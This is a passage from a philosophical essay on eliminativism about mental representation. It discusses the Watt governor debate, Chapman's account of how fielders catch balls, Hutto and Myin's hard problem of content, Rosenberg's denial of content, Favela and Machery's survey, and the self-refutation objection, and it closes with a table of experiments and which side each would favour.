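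This comparison overlooks the fact that a key works only when it is in the lock, whereas a rat with a map could compare two routes before taking either. If it chose the shorter one, the structure of its map would have guided it in the absence of the rooms. People do something similar with maps, so Ramsey has a good reason to stop where he does. But this makes him an eliminativist only about some theories, since on his view whether brains contain maps is an empirical question.

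### The steam-engine governor

In 1995, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder offered James Watt's governor as a model of how a mind might work without representations. The governor steadied early steam engines, which ran unevenly because the load and the heat of the fire kept changing. The engine turned an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine. When the engine slowed down, the arms dropped and the valve opened again.

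If the spindle turns at the same rate as the engine, we can describe the angle θ between each arm and the spindle by the equation

θ″ = ω² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′,

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, θ″ is its acceleration, ω is the speed of the engine, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arm and *r* measures friction at the hinge. The first term describes the outward swing, the second the pull of gravity, and the third the resistance of the hinge. A second equation describes how the speed of the engine depends on the valve, and so on θ. When the arms have settled, θ′ and θ″ are both 0, which gives

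cos θ = *g* / (*l*ω²).

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 revolutions a minute and about 54° at 55. An engineer could therefore work out the speed from the angle. But if the speed suddenly rises from 50 to 55, the arms stay near 44° for a moment, so the angle gives the correct speed only once the arms have settled.

Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The computational governor would contain a number standing for the speed. In Watt's governor, the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other. Van Gelder thought "representing" was too simple a relation to describe this, and that the two equations for angle and speed explained everything the governor did.

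William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argues that supporters of dynamical models are mistaken to think they have done without internal stand-ins. The valve responds to the engine's speed only through the arms, whose angle depends on the speed and which are there for that purpose. If we lifted the arms by hand, the valve would start to close and the engine would slow down, even if it had not been running too fast. Bechtel would say that the arms were misrepresenting the speed.

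Both philosophers can accept the equations and predict the effect of lifting the arms, so no experiment on the governor would settle their dispute. Tonneau seems right to suggest that they simply had different conceptions of representation. Under Baker and colleagues' use-based conception, the angle represents the speed. By Ramsey's standard, the angle seems more like a firing pin with many positions than a representation.

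The example weakens one common argument for eliminativism. The word "represents" does not appear in van Gelder's equations, but it would not appear in a complete physical description of a computer either. So explaining a brain with coupled equations doesn't show that it has no representations. The fact that the angle and the speed affect each other doesn't rule out representations either. If we disconnected the valve, the speed would still control the angle, so we can study each influence separately.

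### Catching a ball and planning a trip

A better argument for eliminativism would describe behaviour that seems to need a certain representation and show that it doesn't. Catching a high ball is a good candidate. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that a fielder can reach the landing place in time without her brain calculating where it is.

Suppose the ball lands *T* seconds after the hit and its horizontal speed is *v*. If we ignore air resistance, its height after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the landing place is *v*(*T* − *t*). A fielder who is already standing there sees the ball at an angle α above the horizon, where

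tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*v*.

So tan α rises at a constant rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind her, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. She can catch the ball by running so as to keep the rate constant, without any internal state that stands for the landing place. We could test this explanation by hiding the ball halfway through its flight. A fielder who relied only on the changing angle would then have nothing to guide her, while one who had worked out the landing place could keep running to it.

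Some researchers hope to extend explanations like this to all of cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Anthony Chemero, who treats an animal and its surroundings as a single coupled system.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that such explanations work best when the thing that matters is present. They called tasks "representation-hungry" if they involve things that are absent, merely possible or imaginary. A person who plans next month's trip by comparing two trains cannot be responding to either train. Something inside her has to stand in for both and let her combine facts she learned at different times.

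An eliminativist can answer that a past event may leave a lasting effect that isn't about the event, as a bruise outlasts a blow without representing it. This may be enough to explain how a monkey looks at a remembered place, since the task requires only that some effect of the cue last until the monkey moves its eyes. It is much less convincing as an explanation of planning, where a person can use the same stored facts to reach many different conclusions. Eliminativists don't yet have an account of planning as specific as Chapman's account of catching.

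Imaginary things also create a difficulty for naturalists who cite them against eliminativists. If a state represents whatever it covaries with, no state could represent a unicorn, because there are no unicorns for it to covary with. People can think about unicorns, so these naturalists need a theory of content that allows for such thoughts.

### Covariation is not content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued in 2012 that no theory is likely to explain how most of the states that scientists call representations could have content. They call this explanatory problem the hard problem of content. Scientists can show covariation, such as a neuron's firing changing reliably with the presence of an edge or the animal's location. But a state with content must also be accurate or inaccurate, and covariation does not make it so.

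The number of rings in a tree covaries with the tree's age but does not represent it. In a very dry year a tree may fail to form a ring, so a 40-year-old tree may have only 39. If a forester counts the rings and concludes that the tree is 39, the mistake is the forester's, because the rings have no content that could be false. Missing rings only weaken the correlation between ring count and age.

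Hutto and Myin's argument is a dilemma about the word "information". If it means covariation, which is all a decoder measures, then information is everywhere in nature but can't be true or false. If it means something like a message, it can be true or false, but nobody has shown how a physical process inside a cell could produce it.

Naturalists usually reply that when the toad's cells fire at cardboard, their function makes this an error. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can explain why toads respond to worms, but they deny that the response represents a worm as being there. A heart that beats irregularly also fails to perform its function, but it doesn't represent anything falsely.

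A naturalist can reply that a heart's job is to move blood, while the job of the toad's cells is to match something outside the toad. When the cells fail to match it, they are inaccurate in a way that a heart cannot be. This is a good answer if inaccuracy is just a failure to match what a state has the job of matching, but Hutto and Myin think inaccuracy requires more. The two sides disagree about what "inaccurate" implies, so further recordings from the toad would not settle the disagreement.

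Hutto and Myin deny content only to what they call basic minds. *Representation crisis* (2024), a commentary that cites Hutto, describes mental representations as something people develop over their lives under the influence of their culture. On this view, an adult who has learned a language can have a false thought about a worm, but a toad cannot. Most of the animal experiments would then have nothing to do with content. The view also creates the problem of explaining how a child without any contentful states could learn what words mean.

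### Storage without content

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg goes further and argues that even people's brains contain no states with content. In *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018), he bases his case on Nobel Prize-winning research, including Eric Kandel's work on memory and the discovery of place cells.

Kandel studied a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches it. After an electric shock to the tail, the slug withdraws the gill more strongly. The memory lasts for minutes if the sensory neurons only release more of the chemical that excites the next cell, and for days or weeks if they grow new connections. This completely explains how the slug's behaviour changes, without referring to anything the connections represent. Researchers later found similar molecular processes in the hippocampus of mammals. Rosenberg concludes that human memory differs from the slug's in the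 number and arrangement of the connections, and that neither involves content.

Rosenberg treats place cells similarly. An experimenter who knows the maze can tell from a rat's place cells where the rat is, but the rat doesn't read its position off its own neurons. The cells fire, other cells respond, and the rat moves. According to Rosenberg, the experimenter supplies the content when she interprets the recording. He also argues more generally that one clump of matter cannot be about another by itself. If some neurons are about Paris only because other neurons treat them as being about Paris, those other neurons must be about Paris too, and we would have to explain what makes them so.

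The argument from shared molecules is weak. A map and an ink stain can be made of the same ink on the same paper, and studying the ink won't tell us which is the map. The new connections in a slug change the strength of one reflex, while the connections among place cells may form a structure that matches a maze. If so, the two differ in the arrangement of their connections, which Rosenberg mentions but doesn't treat as important.

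Rosenberg's argument about interpreters is stronger, because it does not depend on any detail of the research. A naturalist has to deny that representation requires an interpreter. She can say, like Shea, that a map represents the maze because the match between them explains the rat's success, and that later cells only have to respond to the map, not understand it. Rosenberg can accept all of this and still refuse to call the match "content". Stimulating place cells does not help decide between Shea's view and Rosenberg's, because Rosenberg, like Egan, can explain without mentioning content why the mice ran past the reward.

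### Should researchers drop the word?

Favela and Machery's survey suggested that neuroscientists and psychologists are unsure what makes brain activity a representation. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, they argue that this uncertainty could lead to disputes that nobody can resolve. For example, areas of the brain that control movement sometimes become active when people use a concept. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concept, while critics consider it incidental. The two sides can't settle the question with more brain scans unless they agree on what would make the activity a representation.

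Favela and Machery say that researchers should either make the concept of representation more precise or drop it, and they remain neutral about which. They do not ask for a strict definition, since biologists made progress on genes and viruses without one. They expect most scientists to prefer making the concept more precise, but they think dropping it is possible because neuroscientists already have the mathematical tools to describe neural activity in purely causal terms.

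Favela and Machery's position seems to have softened. In *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, they said that researchers appear to use the concept of representation in "unclear and confused ways". According to a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), they have since argued that slightly different uses of the word may be acceptable, and may even help researchers in different fields communicate.

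Dropping the word "representation" would not show that representations don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that a category is unscientific from the claim that nothing belongs to it. Its example is "weed", a category botanists have no use for because it depends on what gardeners want, though weeds certainly exist. Even if Favela and Machery had recommended eliminating the word, they would have been making only the first claim. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker similarly objects that they speak of "mainstream representationalism" when they have shown only that many researchers use a word, perhaps without sharing any theory.

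The main reason to keep the concept of representation is that it has led to successful predictions. In the Othello experiments, for example, researchers used it to predict correctly how editing the network's activations would change its moves. An eliminativist will say that false theories can also be successful. Astronomers once needed solid celestial spheres to explain how the stars kept their positions while circling the Earth. As Ramsey points out, Copernicus and Kepler kept the spheres even after Copernicus had concluded that the Earth turned, which made the stars' sphere unnecessary.

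This comparison is fair if scientists use the word "representation" only out of habit. It fits the Othello experiment less well, because the researchers used their hypothesis to choose which activations to change and to predict the resulting moves. But an eliminativist can make the same prediction by describing those activations as "states that covary with the colour of a square and affect later moves". So the experiment is strong evidence that the network has an internal structure matching the board, which a theory covering only inputs and outputs would leave out, but not that this structure has content beyond the match and its effects.

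### Does eliminativism refute itself?

A person who says there are no beliefs seems to believe what she is saying. C. D. Broad made an objection of this kind in 1925, and many philosophers have repeated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual answer: "There are no beliefs" doesn't contradict itself, and the objection works only if nobody can assert something without believing it, a principle that belongs to the folk theory eliminativists want to replace.

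Churchland compared his critics to someone who argues that vital spirits exist because anyone who denies it must be alive, and must therefore have a vital spirit. This argument assumes its conclusion. Churchland can also say that his brain represents the world accurately, just not in the form of beliefs.

Eliminativists who reject all content cannot give this second answer. Paul Boghossian argued in 1990 that arguments against the content of thoughts work equally well against the content of sentences. If no sentence has content, none is true or false, including the sentence "Nothing has content". The eliminativist could not say that her opponents were wrong. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian assumes that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it is true. An eliminativist could try to develop a different theory of language. They concede that this would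 be very difficult, but think this difficulty makes eliminativism implausible rather than incoherent.

The objection is strongest against Rosenberg. Ramsey denies only that certain internal states function as representations, and Hutto and Myin allow that people who have learned a language can say true and false things. But in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), Rosenberg accepts that even his own sentences are not about anything, and says that they work by rearranging his readers' neural circuits. A bad argument or a blow to the head also rearranges circuits, so Rosenberg needs some way to say that his book leaves readers better informed. It is hard to see how he could do this without the idea that some of their states are accurate. Until he can, his readers have little reason to accept his conclusion, though this does not prove it false.

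### Which results would count?

Some possible results would favour one side in a particular task, and others would leave the dispute where it is.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A decoder recovers a rat's position from its neurons | Neither side |
| Stimulating the neurons changes behaviour in the predicted direction | Neither side, since lifting the governor's arms also does this |
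| Altering one state stops every trip through one door and no others | An internal map over a set of separate responses |
| A rat sees from behind glass that someone has moved the food, and then takes the right route from several new starting points | An internal map that the rat can update without practice |
| Fielders cannot continue towards the landing place once the ball is hidden | Control by the changing angle, with no representation of the landing place |
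| A monkey forgets the cue whenever it has to change its posture during the delay | A memory that the monkey keeps in its posture rather than in a separate internal record |

The two results that favour a map would be evidence against the view that rats navigate by detectors and reflexes alone. They should also persuade Ramsey that the rat has a representation, since a map that guides action meets his challenge. If researchers instead found results like the last two across many tasks, including ones that involve planning, the case for internal representations would be much weaker.

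Hutto, Myin and Rosenberg could accept any of these results. They can grant that a rat has an internal structure that matches the maze, that the rat relies on it, and that the rat makes mistakes when the two don't match. They can still deny that the structure represents the maze. A naturalist who thinks these facts are all there is to representing the maze would predict the same behaviour.
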